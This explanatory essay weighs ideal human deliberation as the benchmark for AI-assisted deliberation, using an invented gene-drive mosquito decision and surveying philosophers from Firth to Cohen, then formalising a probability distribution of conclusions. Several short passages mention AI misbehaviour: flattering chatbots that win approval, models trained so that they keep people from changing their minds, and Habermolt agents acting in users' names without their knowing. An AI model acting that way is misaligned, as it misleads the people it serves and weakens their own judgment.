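# Ideal human deliberation as a standard for judging AI-assisted deliberation

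## What does it mean to judge AI by ideal human deliberation?

Deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against possible answers to a question before settling on one. People can deliberate alone, for example about a job offer or a medical treatment, or together, as in a jury, a parliament or a citizens' assembly (a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to study a public question). A deliberation scheme is any procedure that takes a question and returns a conclusion after reasoning or discussion, and a run is one complete pass through it. A jury trial, for instance, is a scheme, and the verdict in a particular case is the conclusion of one run.

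Governments use artificial intelligence when they consult citizens, mostly in pilots and one-off projects. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* covers 50 cases from 22 countries, with uses ranging from translation and transcription to live facilitation. Some of these systems help people think through a question, and others nearly do the thinking for them. Judging either kind requires a standard for what counts as a good result. One proposal is to compare the conclusions reached with AI to those people would reach if they deliberated under ideal conditions, with enough time, sound information and whatever else good deliberation needs.

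### What AI does in a deliberation

The most modest use of AI is to inform one person. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot for American voters. A voter picks a ballot measure and chooses how to talk about it. The chatbot can explain the measure, argue against the voter's position, or ask which values lie behind that position and what would change it, but the voter still draws the conclusion.

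AI can also mediate a group. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each participant writes a short opinion, and a language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system counts the predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election. The participants write criticisms of the winning statement, and the machine then drafts and selects again.

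In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and a judge, usually a human, picks the winner. AI can also deliberate in people's place. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) study a public website they built, also called Habermolt, where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps a written memory of their views. The agent can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion in the user's name and rank the proposed group statements. Users can correct all of this afterwards, but they may not know at the time that their agent is taking part.

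### The mosquito case

The government of an imaginary country where malaria is common must decide what to do about gene-drive mosquitoes. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, rather than the usual half or so, so it can spread through a wild population within a few generations. In the version the government is considering, more and more females become unable to produce eggs as the change spreads, and the population collapses. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that this has happened in large laboratory cages. Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops such mosquitoes, says in *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026) that nobody has yet released any in the wild and that it hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030.

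The invented country has three options:

- **Trial.** It releases gene-drive mosquitoes in a confined field trial, studies what happens and then decides again.
- **Refusal.** It keeps the mosquitoes out and goes on with bed nets, insecticides, drugs and vaccines.
- **Release.** It releases mosquitoes with a self-sustaining drive on the mainland at once. No later government can take this back.

Two features of the case are stipulations because experts dispute the facts behind them. One is that the trial is confined. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* warns that any field trial of some self-propagating drives would arguably carry a substantial risk of eventual international spread. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”*, hold that trials would be safe on remote oceanic islands whose mosquitoes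 do not interbreed with others. The invented trial takes place on such an island and uses a drive that stops working after a limited time, one of the self-limiting designs that *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* lists. These precautions mean the trial would reveal less about how the self-sustaining drive behaves on a continent.

The other stipulation is that release is irreversible. According to *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives*, a single release of a self-sustaining drive could in theory spread the change to every population of the species, though natural genetic variation makes it uncertain how far it would spread. The example of the invented country only requires that nobody could recall the mosquitoes.

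Reasonable people could want different things here. Malaria kills about half a million people a year in sub-Saharan Africa, by Lanzaro and Kormos's figure, and each year of delay in releasing gene-edited mosquitoes accounts for some of those deaths. But Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* raises the possibility that the mosquitoes cross into countries that never consented. The issue is already political. Burkina Faso's government suspended Target Malaria's project there in August 2025.

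### Three standards for a good conclusion

Suppose the country's citizens consider the question with the help of an AI scheme, which returns "trial". Is that a good result?

Judging an AI's influence on deliberation takes more than asking whether it changed anyone's mind. A citizen who learns from a chatbot how gene drives work and switches sides may well have benefited. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* adds that if developers reward a model for leaving views unchanged, the model may end up keeping people from changing their minds even when they want to. Evaluators therefore need to tell good influence from bad, and they have three standards to choose from: a known correct answer, the participants' approval, and the conclusion people would reach under better conditions.

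A known correct answer is the best of these wherever one exists. For example, if a debate is about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the experimenters can see the photograph but the judge cannot, they can simply count how often the judge picks the right animal. Much research on AI oversight assumes something similar. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), assumes that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory, even when human judges cannot see it immediately.

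Parts of the mosquito question are like this. The trial would settle whether the drive spreads among the island's mosquitoes. But the country cannot measure how much risk it may impose on neighbours who have not agreed, or how to weigh that risk against the deaths of children at home. Even some of the factual answers would come too late, since the full effects of a release would become known only after it had happened, and nobody can undo it. Irving and Askell (2019) note a more general difficulty in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Researchers want schemes like debate for problems that have no other source of truth, because if one existed they could train AI systems on it directly. The problems where such schemes would be most useful therefore have no answer key to check the results against.

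Participants' approval is easy to collect, and for some questions, such as where a group of friends should eat, it is nearly all the evidence we need. On harder questions approval can mislead, because people judge the result with the same biases and gaps in knowledge that they brought to the question, plus any that the scheme has added. A flattering chatbot will do well on this measure. The makers of CivicChats built it to push back because they think many popular chatbots simply agree with their users.

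There is some direct evidence that users' ratings of a chatbot do not reliably reflect its effects on their views. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 people in the United States. Most discussed policy proposals with one of six chatbots, while the rest talked about travel. Participants rated the chatbots quite differently for accuracy, persuasiveness and enjoyment. DeepSeek's model did well, and GPT-5 scored significantly lower on most measures. Yet the researchers found no overall significant difference between the six in how they moved people's views. This doesn't prove that the effects were equal, but it suggests that a developer who ranked the six by their ratings would have learned little about how the conversations had changed anyone's opinions.

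For groups, Tessler and colleagues have a different worry, that a mediator optimising for endorsement among thousands of people might produce short, bland statements that nobody objects to. For example, "The country should take the views of all its citizens on mosquitoes seriously" would win wide approval without deciding anything. This is a conjecture about larger groups. In the experiments, which used groups of up to five, the Habermas Machine's statements were informative.

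When agents deliberate in people's place, it is unclear whose approval the scheme records. On Habermolt, the agents themselves rank the statements. Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote from memory were more alike than opinions they wrote after an interview on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for the first group and 0.649 for the second, on a measure where 1 means no detectable difference. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the researchers grant that diversity is an imperfect sign of faithful representation. But if the agents' opinions reflected the language model's habits more than their users' views, high agreement among the agents would not show that their users agreed.

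### The answer people would give without their limitations

The remaining standard is what people would conclude under better conditions. In 2019, Irving and Askell gave an influential version of it as a definition of alignment, the goal of making AI systems reliably do what humans want. They note that asking people what they want may produce poor answers, because people have biases, including a bias towards their own group, and may lack the knowledge, time or capacity to work a question through. They argue that a right answer can still be a meaningful notion in such cases. They imagine someone who has been helped to see and avoid their own biases, has all the knowledge in the world, and can think for as long as they like. Alignment could then mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed".

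Irving and Askell identify ideal human deliberation with reflective equilibrium, philosophers' term for the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together after the person has revised each in light of the other. Philosophers have proposed several other accounts of the ideal, and these differ on which human limitations to remove.

Ideal deliberation is an appealing standard for a question like the mosquitoes because citizens who will never agree on the answer may still agree on a fair and well-informed way to reach one. Hewitt and colleagues make this argument for their own standard. Since nobody can observe an ideal deliberation, they compare chatbots with a real one that stands in for it, the deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions before and after balanced briefings, small-group discussion and questions to experts. Hewitt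 and colleagues concede that agreement on procedure has limits, because someone must choose what goes into the briefing and no such choice is free of all bias.

At a more basic level, Irving and Askell think it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for actual human beings. Following the economist Robert Sugden, they reject the idea that each of us contains a perfectly rational person whose real answer would appear if we stripped away a faulty layer of psychology, though their definition can suggest this. Moral judgment comes from a messy combination of brain processes in which reasoning has a limited part, so it is hard to say what would be left once the "limitations" were gone. Perhaps a citizen with unlimited time would form a view about gene drives while deliberating, rather than uncover one that was there all along, and might have formed a different one.

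They also discuss only the values of a single person, which they consider hard enough already. The mosquito question is for a whole country to decide, so applying the standard to it goes a step beyond what they defined.

### Why the standard is a distribution

If people's conclusion can depend on how they reach it, there may be no single conclusion that they would reach under ideal conditions. Even under the best conditions anyone could arrange, the country's assembly could open with a nurse who has watched children die of malaria, or with a farmer who asks what else in the wetlands eats mosquitoes. Good rules can ensure that the assembly hears both, but one of them must still speak first, and the rules can't determine who thinks of a compromise or when. Two runs of the same assembly might therefore end in different conclusions without anyone having reasoned badly.

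The standard is therefore a probability distribution, called the reference distribution. For each possible conclusion to a question, it gives the probability that a given group of people would reach that conclusion if they deliberated under stated ideal conditions. For the mosquitoes, it gives the probabilities of trial, refusal and release, which add up to one.

A run that ends in a narrow majority for the trial counts the same as one that ends in unanimity for it, so these probabilities are not shares of the vote. The distribution also depends on which group deliberates. In Irving and Askell's example of a trust game, one player hands over money and another decides how much to return, and the right amount may differ between communities. Citizens of a neighbouring country downwind of the release might have a quite different distribution from citizens of the country that decides.

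It is an open question whether ideal deliberators would reach different conclusions, but a distribution can represent either case. If every run would end the same way, all the probability falls on one conclusion, and the standard works like a known correct answer. A single answer cannot represent a split. If that answer were "trial", a scheme that returned "refusal" would count as wrong even if good deliberation often ended there, and a scheme that always returned "trial" would look perfect even though it ruled out a conclusion that well-informed people might have reached.

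Irving and Askell expect people to go on disagreeing about some questions even at reflective equilibrium. They suggest that an AI system that recognises such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or hand the question back for more human deliberation. They hope that inaction is usually a safe fallback. The mosquito case casts doubt on this, because people die of malaria while the country waits. Still, the country could decide again after a refusal or a trial, but not after a release. A scheme that reported only the most likely conclusion would not warn the government that ideal deliberators might have disagreed about an irreversible decision.

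## Which conditions make deliberation ideal?

A reference distribution depends on which conditions the evaluator calls ideal, and philosophers have proposed several sets of them. Some philosophers imagine a single person who knows far more and reasons far better than anyone does, while others imagine a discussion among free and equal people. Most of them wanted to explain what "right" means, what is good for a person, or when a law is legitimate, rather than to judge procedures. An evaluator who borrows their conditions has to ask which human failings each set removes and how closely the idealized people still resemble the actual ones.

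### From ideal observer to ideal adviser

Roderick Firth gave one of the most demanding accounts in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them at once as vividly as if they were in view. Firth excluded ethical facts because including them would make the definition circular. The observer is also consistent, has no stake in the matter, feels no love or hatred for particular people, and is otherwise a normal human being.

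These conditions remove ignorance, partiality and weak imagination, but they also remove what makes each person different. Firth's observer has no country, so on the mosquito question it would weigh harm to a child equally on either side of the border and give both countries the same verdict. That may be a reasonable way to define moral truth, but a reference distribution belongs to a given group of people.

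In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a person's actual desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts it with the relevant facts. He ruled out rewards, evaluative language and the therapist's prestige, so that only facts and logic could change the desire. For example, a citizen might want to keep gene-drive mosquitoes out because she thinks a bite would alter her own genes. Her wish would probably fade in this therapy. If her reason is instead that she dislikes interfering with wild species, her wish might well survive, and Brandt would then count it as rational.

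The therapy uses "all available relevant information". According to Velleman (1988), available information is roughly the science of the person's own day and whatever else public evidence supports. Loeb (1995) objects that this limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. The limit is easier to defend for a public decision, because a government has to act on the science it has.

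Brandt also wanted his test to "keep some touch with reality", so he counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the facts would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that the word "actually" does not help him, because what would happen in a therapy that nobody has undergone is still hypothetical. An evaluator who talks about what citizens "would" conclude faces the same difficulty.

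Better information can also change what a person needs. crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. It would be good for them to look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and so wouldn't want to look it up. Philosophers call it the conditional fallacy when the condition in a definition, here full information, changes what the definition is meant to capture.

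The mosquito trial is a similar case. Fully informed citizens would already know how the drive behaves on the island and on the mainland, so they would have little reason to want a trial, except perhaps to reassure the neighbours. An evaluator who assumed full information would nearly eliminate "trial" from the reference distribution, even though a trial may be the wisest choice for people who don't know what would happen.

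The standard remedy is to ask the informed person for advice. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines an improved version, A+, of an actual person, A. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were in A's position. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed this formula to avoid the problem in the cinema example. An adviser who has no use for the film times can still want you to look them up.

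In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of him, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make things worse, and that clear liquids would help. So he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, however unappealing Lonnie finds them. Lonnie-Plus corrects Lonnie's mistake about what will help him, but takes his constitution and circumstances as they are. Railton accepts that, on his account, repulsive things could be part of some people's good.

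Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, which the adviser knows, and not because the adviser thinks they are good for him. He compares this to a physical process with a one-in-five chance of happening. An ideally informed person would assign it that probability, but their judgment would not explain why the chance is one in five. The comparison is persuasive for dehydration, but it is harder to say which facts would settle how much risk a country may impose on its neighbours.

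### Can one person take in everything?

Railton's adviser must understand what each option would be like for the person. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could do this for all the lives a person might lead. As crazy88's post reconstructs it, the argument is that we can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave us unable to experience another without bias.

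Suppose an adviser to the mosquito country must know what it is like to bury a child who died of malaria, and also what it is like to live off the wetlands without ever losing a child. If the adviser lives the bereaved life first, it will affect how they experience the other. Sobel considers having the adviser forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so the adviser might still misjudge it, and the process might also drive them insane.

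Sobel raises two other difficulties. A person's outlook changes over the years, so there may be many idealised versions of the same person, with conflicting advice and no obvious way to choose among them. An idealised self who is used to perfection might also decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be after severe brain damage.

One could resist the argument by doubting that experience matters so much. Anton Tupa, in a thesis quoted in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense". On this view, an adviser could judge a life from facts about it. That seems plausible for judging how bad dehydration is, but much less so for grief. *Against utilitarianism* itself rejects a different assumption, that an ideal judge must never make mistakes. If the adviser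 only has to be better than we are, imperfect memories of other lives are tolerable.

crazy88 and their co-author try a different route. Their post asks whether Sobel's objections also threaten coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to guide a powerful AI by what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. They imagine developing many versions of a person along different paths and letting some of these vote and trade in a parliament. No member has to live every life and forget it, and voting settles the conflicts between them. The authors claim only that this avoids three of Sobel's four objections. The parliament could still be biased against ordinary lives, none of its members could compare their own life with all the others, and someone would have to choose the members.

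Conflicting advice is less of a problem for a reference distribution, which can give some probability to each piece of advice. The evaluator must still decide how much weight to give each version of the person.

Rosati (1995), who calls theories like Brandt's and Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts, asks why the adviser's verdict should matter to the person who receives it. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who bluntly points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, the adviser must be able to feel for them. If the woman lacks that capacity, the advice may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie simply because an imaginary version of her craves it.

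Rosati adds that the adviser may not be a coherent person. To compare a life of sympathy with a life of deliberate insensitivity, the adviser would have to appreciate each as someone living it would. Anyone adaptable enough to do that might no longer have a character of their own on which to base a preference between the two lives.

Railton can reply that his account never asks us to adopt the adviser's tastes. A+ may love poetry and have no interest in football, and still want A to buy a season ticket, because the question is about A's life. This reply answers the complaint that informed people want different things for themselves. It does not fully answer Rosati, who also worries about what the adviser cares about when giving advice. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside their own desires when imagining A's position. He treats this as a problem of measurement,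 since giving people the information may disturb the desires we want to learn about. The reply also does not help with Sobel's objection, because an adviser must still understand the options to compare them.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self cannot want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want, so what it can reasonably recommend depends on what it could reliably tell me. Suppose an all-knowing adviser sees that releasing the mosquitoes immediately would be harmless. Release would still be reckless for a government without that knowledge. The adviser should recommend release if it can pass on the evidence. Otherwise, a trial looks more sensible. Railton's formula alone does not specify whether the adviser can pass on the evidence.

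The best response to these problems may be to require less information. Murphy (1999) suggests that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin similarly argues that Rosati's arguments apply to a person who knows everything about her options, and that Rosati might accept an account in which the person knows only what she is capable of knowing. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, keeps full information but proposes to count a person's ideals as part of what moves her. The blunt woman might then have reason to heed a kinder adviser, provided she already wishes she were kinder. If she doesn't, Rosati's objection still stands.

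### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls starts from considered judgments, the moral judgments people make when they are in a fit state to make them. He leaves out those a person makes hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain. The person then looks for principles that would explain the remaining judgments, and may revise the principles or the judgments where they conflict. The person does not need to be all-knowing to do this.

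Suppose a citizen believes that no country may impose a permanent risk on people who haven't agreed to it. She also thinks her country was right to drain a mosquito-filled marsh years ago, although this destroyed a fishery downstream. To resolve the inconsistency, she could decide that the drainage was wrong, or she could narrow her principle, perhaps to risks that the people affected cannot escape or be compensated for. She could not settle this choice by learning more about mosquitoes. Reflective equilibrium deals with such inconsistencies, which even well-informed people may have.

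Rawls describes two versions of the process. In the modest one, a person only smooths out irregularities in the views they already hold. In the ambitious one, they also consider all the plausible rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. Rawls is more interested in the ambitious version, though he doubts anyone could complete it.

Reflective equilibrium changes the person less than Firth's conditions do. It lets them keep their moral convictions until they find reason to revise them. Brandt considered this a defect, arguing that coherence does not make convictions credible, since a set of fictions can be coherent too. If the citizen cares little about foreigners and adjusts her principles to match, she may reach equilibrium with her prejudice intact.

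Irving and Askell's definition of alignment starts with Rawls's process and adds something close to full information, a condition that Brandt avoided and Sobel attacked. An evaluator can use Rawls's process without that condition.

### Discussion among free and equal people

Someone thinking alone, however carefully, may miss what others would have told them. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher after whom DeepMind named its machine, argues that moral rules must in principle be tested in discussion rather than by each individual alone. In the test that Habermas (1998) describes in *Communicative Ethics*, each participant has to take up the perspective of all the others to see whether everyone could accept the rule.

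The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces his ideal to his account of the salons of an earlier period, where people were supposed to discuss matters of common concern as equals, free of social and economic pressure. It was probably never fully realised there. The reference site WordDisk lists the rules that he later associated with it:

- Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
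- Everyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- Nobody may use coercion to stop a speaker from exercising these rights, and this includes internal coercion, such as fear.

These rules remove coercion and exclusion, and they let participants bring their own needs and attitudes. Unlike Firth, Habermas does not require anyone to be omniscient or disinterested. Participants correct each other's ignorance and bias by objecting. The rules are awkward for the mosquito case because they also admit people in neighbouring countries, who can speak and act too. The discussion is then no longer one among the citizens of the country that decides.

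In the 1970s critics argued that nobody could prove that any list of conditions for ideal deliberation was complete, so oppression might persist through a gap nobody had noticed. The criticism is fair, and it is a reason to treat any such list as open to revision.

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen applied similar ideas to democratic institutions in a 1989 essay. He describes a deliberative democracy as an association whose members govern its affairs through public deliberation. According to the blog summary *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (2011), such politics focuses on the common good, requires some visible form of equality among citizens, and shapes their identities and interests.

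Cohen's ideal procedure has four conditions. Participants are free, bound only by the results of their deliberation and by its preconditions. They give reasons for and against proposals, and only the quality of those reasons should decide the outcome. They have equal standing under the rules, and wealth and power do not affect their chances to contribute. They aim at an agreement that everyone has reason to accept. Cohen recognizes that they may not reach one even under ideal conditions, in which case they vote under some form of majority rule.

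Because deliberation shapes people's interests, Cohen's ideal may preserve less of their starting views than Brandt's would. A citizen may enter the assembly wanting what is best for her village and leave wanting something she can defend to the whole country. Cohen would count that change as a success of the procedure, but his conditions don't determine whether the new aim is more truly hers than the old one.

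*Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) discusses a later essay in which Cohen acknowledges that he and Habermas both simply stipulate away inequalities of power to obtain an idealised model. An evaluator can easily stipulate that nobody has power over anyone else. It is much harder to work out what a tenant farmer would say if his landlord had never had power over him, because years of dependence may have shaped what he wants and what he dares to ask for.

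### Whose way of speaking counts as reasoning?

Rules of discussion can favour some speakers even if nobody silences anyone. Iris Marion Young argued in *Communication and the Other* (1996) that deliberative theorists tend to treat one style of speech as neutral. This style is assertive, general and dispassionate, and it moves in orderly steps from premises to conclusion. People with more education and status are more likely to have learned it. Young proposed that deliberation should also include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling.

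Lynn Sanders argues in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that some people are less likely to get a hearing even when their reasons are good, and that they may not know it because their listeners don't notice their own prejudice. She cites research on American juries, where men and people of higher status tended to talk more and were more likely to become foreman. She also thinks that calls for calm, moderate talk can discredit the people with the most cause for anger. She proposes testimony instead, in which people tell their own stories in their own way without first having to find common ground.

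Suppose a mother breaks down while telling the mosquito assembly about the night her son died. An epidemiologist then reports the child mortality rate for her district. If the assembly counts only the rate as a reason, it loses part of what she told it, such as how far away the clinic was or what the family gave up to get there.

A defender of Habermas could reply that his rules already protect people's freedom to express their needs, and that juries which ignore women fall short of the ideal. This answers the evidence from juries well, because that evidence comes from deliberation under ordinary conditions. It answers Young less well, because people can be free to tell a story without others having to count it as a reason, and Cohen's requirement to give reasons can be read narrowly.

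This sort of bias would be particularly hard to detect in the reference distribution. If the rules give testimony too little weight, it will get too little weight in every run, so repeating the deliberation will not expose the mistake. A moving story can also mislead. One death after a vaccination may frighten an assembly more than thousands of deaths from malaria. A sensible rule might admit testimony as evidence of what people have experienced, while allowing others to ask how common those experiences are. But the more an evaluator specifies about what real equality requires, the more disputed questions the evaluator settles before the participants can discuss them.

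### The choices that a definition must make

An evaluator can't copy any of these accounts directly into a definition, because each was developed for a different purpose and leaves some conditions unstated. The evaluator must still specify who takes part, what they know, how long they have, how capable they are, how they exchange reasons, what protects them from manipulation, and when they stop. Organisers of deliberative polls make the same choices within limits of money and time.

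Each choice can change the conclusion. In the mosquito case, full information makes a trial nearly pointless, and letting the neighbours take part may make refusal more likely. Requiring unanimity could leave the assembly with no conclusion where a majority vote would give one. The table compares two accounts that differ on all seven choices. Where an account doesn't specify a choice, the entry gives what its other conditions imply.

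| Choice | Railton's ideal adviser | Cohen's ideal procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One person, who advises their own less informed self | All members of the association, as equals |
| Information | Every fact about the person and their circumstances | What the members know and tell each other |
| Time | None needed for inquiry, since the adviser already knows everything | Enough to look for reasons that all can accept, with no fixed length |
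| Abilities | Unlimited thought and imagination, with no errors in choosing means to ends | Ordinary human ability to give and weigh reasons |
| Rules of exchange | None, since nobody else takes part | Anyone may make or criticise proposals, and must give reasons |
| Protection from manipulation | No separate safeguard, but complete knowledge makes deception difficult | Wealth and power give nobody a better chance to contribute, and only reasons should decide |
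| Stopping rule | The adviser settles what they would want in the person's place, and ties are possible | Consensus or, failing that, a majority vote |

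## How can the distribution of conclusions be defined precisely?

An evaluator can write the reference distribution as

P(y | q, G, C, t)

This is the probability that group G reaches conclusion y on question q after deliberating under conditions C for time t. The vertical bar means "given", and the evaluator fixes everything to the right of it.

- *y* is a conclusion. The evaluator needs a complete list of conclusions that don't overlap, including "no conclusion" if the group might fail to reach one. It matters how finely the list divides them. If refusal has a probability of 50% and trial 40%, refusal is the likeliest conclusion. But if the evaluator splits refusal into "refuse for five years" and "refuse permanently", at 25% each, the likeliest conclusion is trial.
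- *q* is the question, including its wording and any options the participants receive. If the question is only "Should we release the mosquitoes?", somebody has to think of the trial.
- *G* is the group whose conclusion we want to know, such as the citizens of the mosquito country. If an assembly chosen by lot deliberates for them, the evaluator must say whether every run has the same members or a new draw. New draws add variation, because some assemblies will contain more farmers and others more nurses.
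- *C* covers the remaining conditions, from the briefing to the rule that turns the members' views into one conclusion.
- *t* is how long the group deliberates before the evaluator records its conclusion. It could be part of C, but keeping it separate makes it easy to compare the same assembly at different times.

For example, P(trial | q, G, C, six weeks) = 0.7 means that if the deliberation were restarted many times under the same conditions, about 70% of the runs would have reached the conclusion "trial" after six weeks.

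Those runs can differ only in what the evaluator has left open, such as who speaks first. An evaluator who also fixed the speaking order would probably find less variation, and one who fixed every detail down to the participants' brain cells might find none. So the variation depends partly on the definition as well as on the citizens. A sensible policy is to fix whatever makes deliberation better or worse and leave the rest to chance. C would then include a good briefing but leave open whether the nurse speaks before the farmer, because neither order is better.

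### Chance, ignorance and disagreement

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses "spread" to mean unpredictability in what a person would want, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The term applies whether the outcome is truly random, depends on facts that nobody knows, or would take too much computation to work out. This broad definition may be good enough for a machine that has to act on its best guess, but an evaluator needs to separate chance from ignorance, because gathering evidence reduces only the ignorance.

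Suppose two evaluators both put the probability of a trial at 50%. Ama has good evidence that half of all runs end in a trial. Kofi is sure that every run would end the same way, but he doesn't know whether that would be in a trial or in refusal. Kofi could learn the whole distribution from one completed run, while Ama would learn almost nothing from it. Ama's 50% describes the reference distribution, whereas Kofi's reflects his uncertainty about which conclusion has all the probability.

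Most evaluators will face both problems at once. If seven out of ten runs end in a trial, the natural estimate is 70%, but it is rough. Even if only half of all runs ended that way, there would be about a one in six chance of seeing seven or more in a sample of ten. A thousand runs would narrow the estimate to within about three percentage points, but would not make the next run any easier to predict.

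Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that, if it could work out everyone's wishes perfectly, it would find that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition. The 99% measures the AI's confidence in its estimate, and the 78–82% is a share of people. Neither is the probability of a conclusion. For example, if 80% of an assembly favoured a trial in every run and the assembly decided by majority vote, the probability of a trial would be 100%.

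Evaluators can also disagree about which conditions to fix. If one includes neighbouring countries in the assembly and another includes only citizens, they may arrive at quite different probabilities without either making a mistake, because they are describing different distributions. Running both assemblies more times would not settle which distribution is the right standard.

### Six weeks or six months

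Suppose the mosquito country could somehow learn the reference distribution for each of two assemblies that differ only in how long they last. The numbers are invented.

| Conclusion | After six weeks | After six months | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Refusal | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Release | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At six weeks, the trial might look like a cautious compromise. Over the following months, members might find out how little they can learn from a short-lived drive on a remote island about a permanent one on the mainland, and some might decide that the trial isn't worth its cost. A worse explanation is equally easy to imagine: the members most worried about malaria could get tired and stop arguing. Both explanations fit the same percentages, so we can't tell from them whether the longer deliberation was better. We also can't tell how individual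 runs moved. At least 30% of the runs must have changed their conclusion, but the 10% that favour release after six months need not be the same runs that favoured it after six weeks.

Averaging the distributions for the two lengths gives a distribution that no assembly in the example has. It would be right for an assembly that tossed a coin to decide whether to sit for six weeks or six months, which nobody proposed. An evaluator who averaged them because they couldn't choose a length would put trial well ahead, at 55%, although refusal is the most likely conclusion of the longer deliberation.

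Equal weighting is also a choice, though it may look neutral. If the six-week assembly gets a weight of w and the six-month assembly gets the rest, the average probability of a trial is 0.4 + 0.3w and that of refusal is 0.5 − 0.3w, so trial is more probable than refusal only when w is greater than one sixth. The result also depends on how many versions the evaluator considers. If someone adds a seven-month assembly with the same results as the six-month one, equal weighting gives trial 50% and refusal 40%, instead of 55% and 35%.

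Averaging is reasonable in some other cases. If the length of an assembly varies by chance, that variation belongs in the distribution. If an evaluator has settled on six months but doesn't know which of two estimates is correct, an average weighted by the evidence may be the best single prediction. But there is no fact about the probability that six weeks is the right length, as there is about how often an assembly ends in a trial. So it is better to report both distributions and say which is the standard and why.

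### Christiano's imagined thinker

The mosquito example describes its conditions in ordinary words, such as "a good briefing". Researchers who wanted a goal for a very powerful AI have tried to be more exact. Their general approach, indirect normativity, specifies an AI's values indirectly, for example through what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines a function U, where U(w) is how good I would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should then choose the action with the highest expected U.

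The phrase "an idealised process of reflection" still needs a definition. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes one. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a catastrophe. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

He posted a summary on LessWrong as *formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion below it fills in the construction:

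1. Take brain scans of a real person, and define H as a mathematical model of that person's brain that explains the scans.
2. Define T as a computer with unlimited memory and no limit on its running time. The definition of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, would do.
3. Let H use T to think, run simulations and do anything else that seems useful.
4. Adopt whatever values H eventually decides on as the AI's goal.

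Nobody has to carry out this process. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define and extremely hard to compute. Christiano hoped that an AI could reason about what H would probably decide without running the whole process, much as we can be confident that H would not choose a world full of torture.

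A precise definition may still be useless in practice. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagines replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original data. The definition could then begin with an instruction to search for the data that match the code. It would pick out the same person and the same values, but an AI that had only this definition could not even work out that torture is bad. Evaluators must be able to estimate a reference distribution as well as define it.

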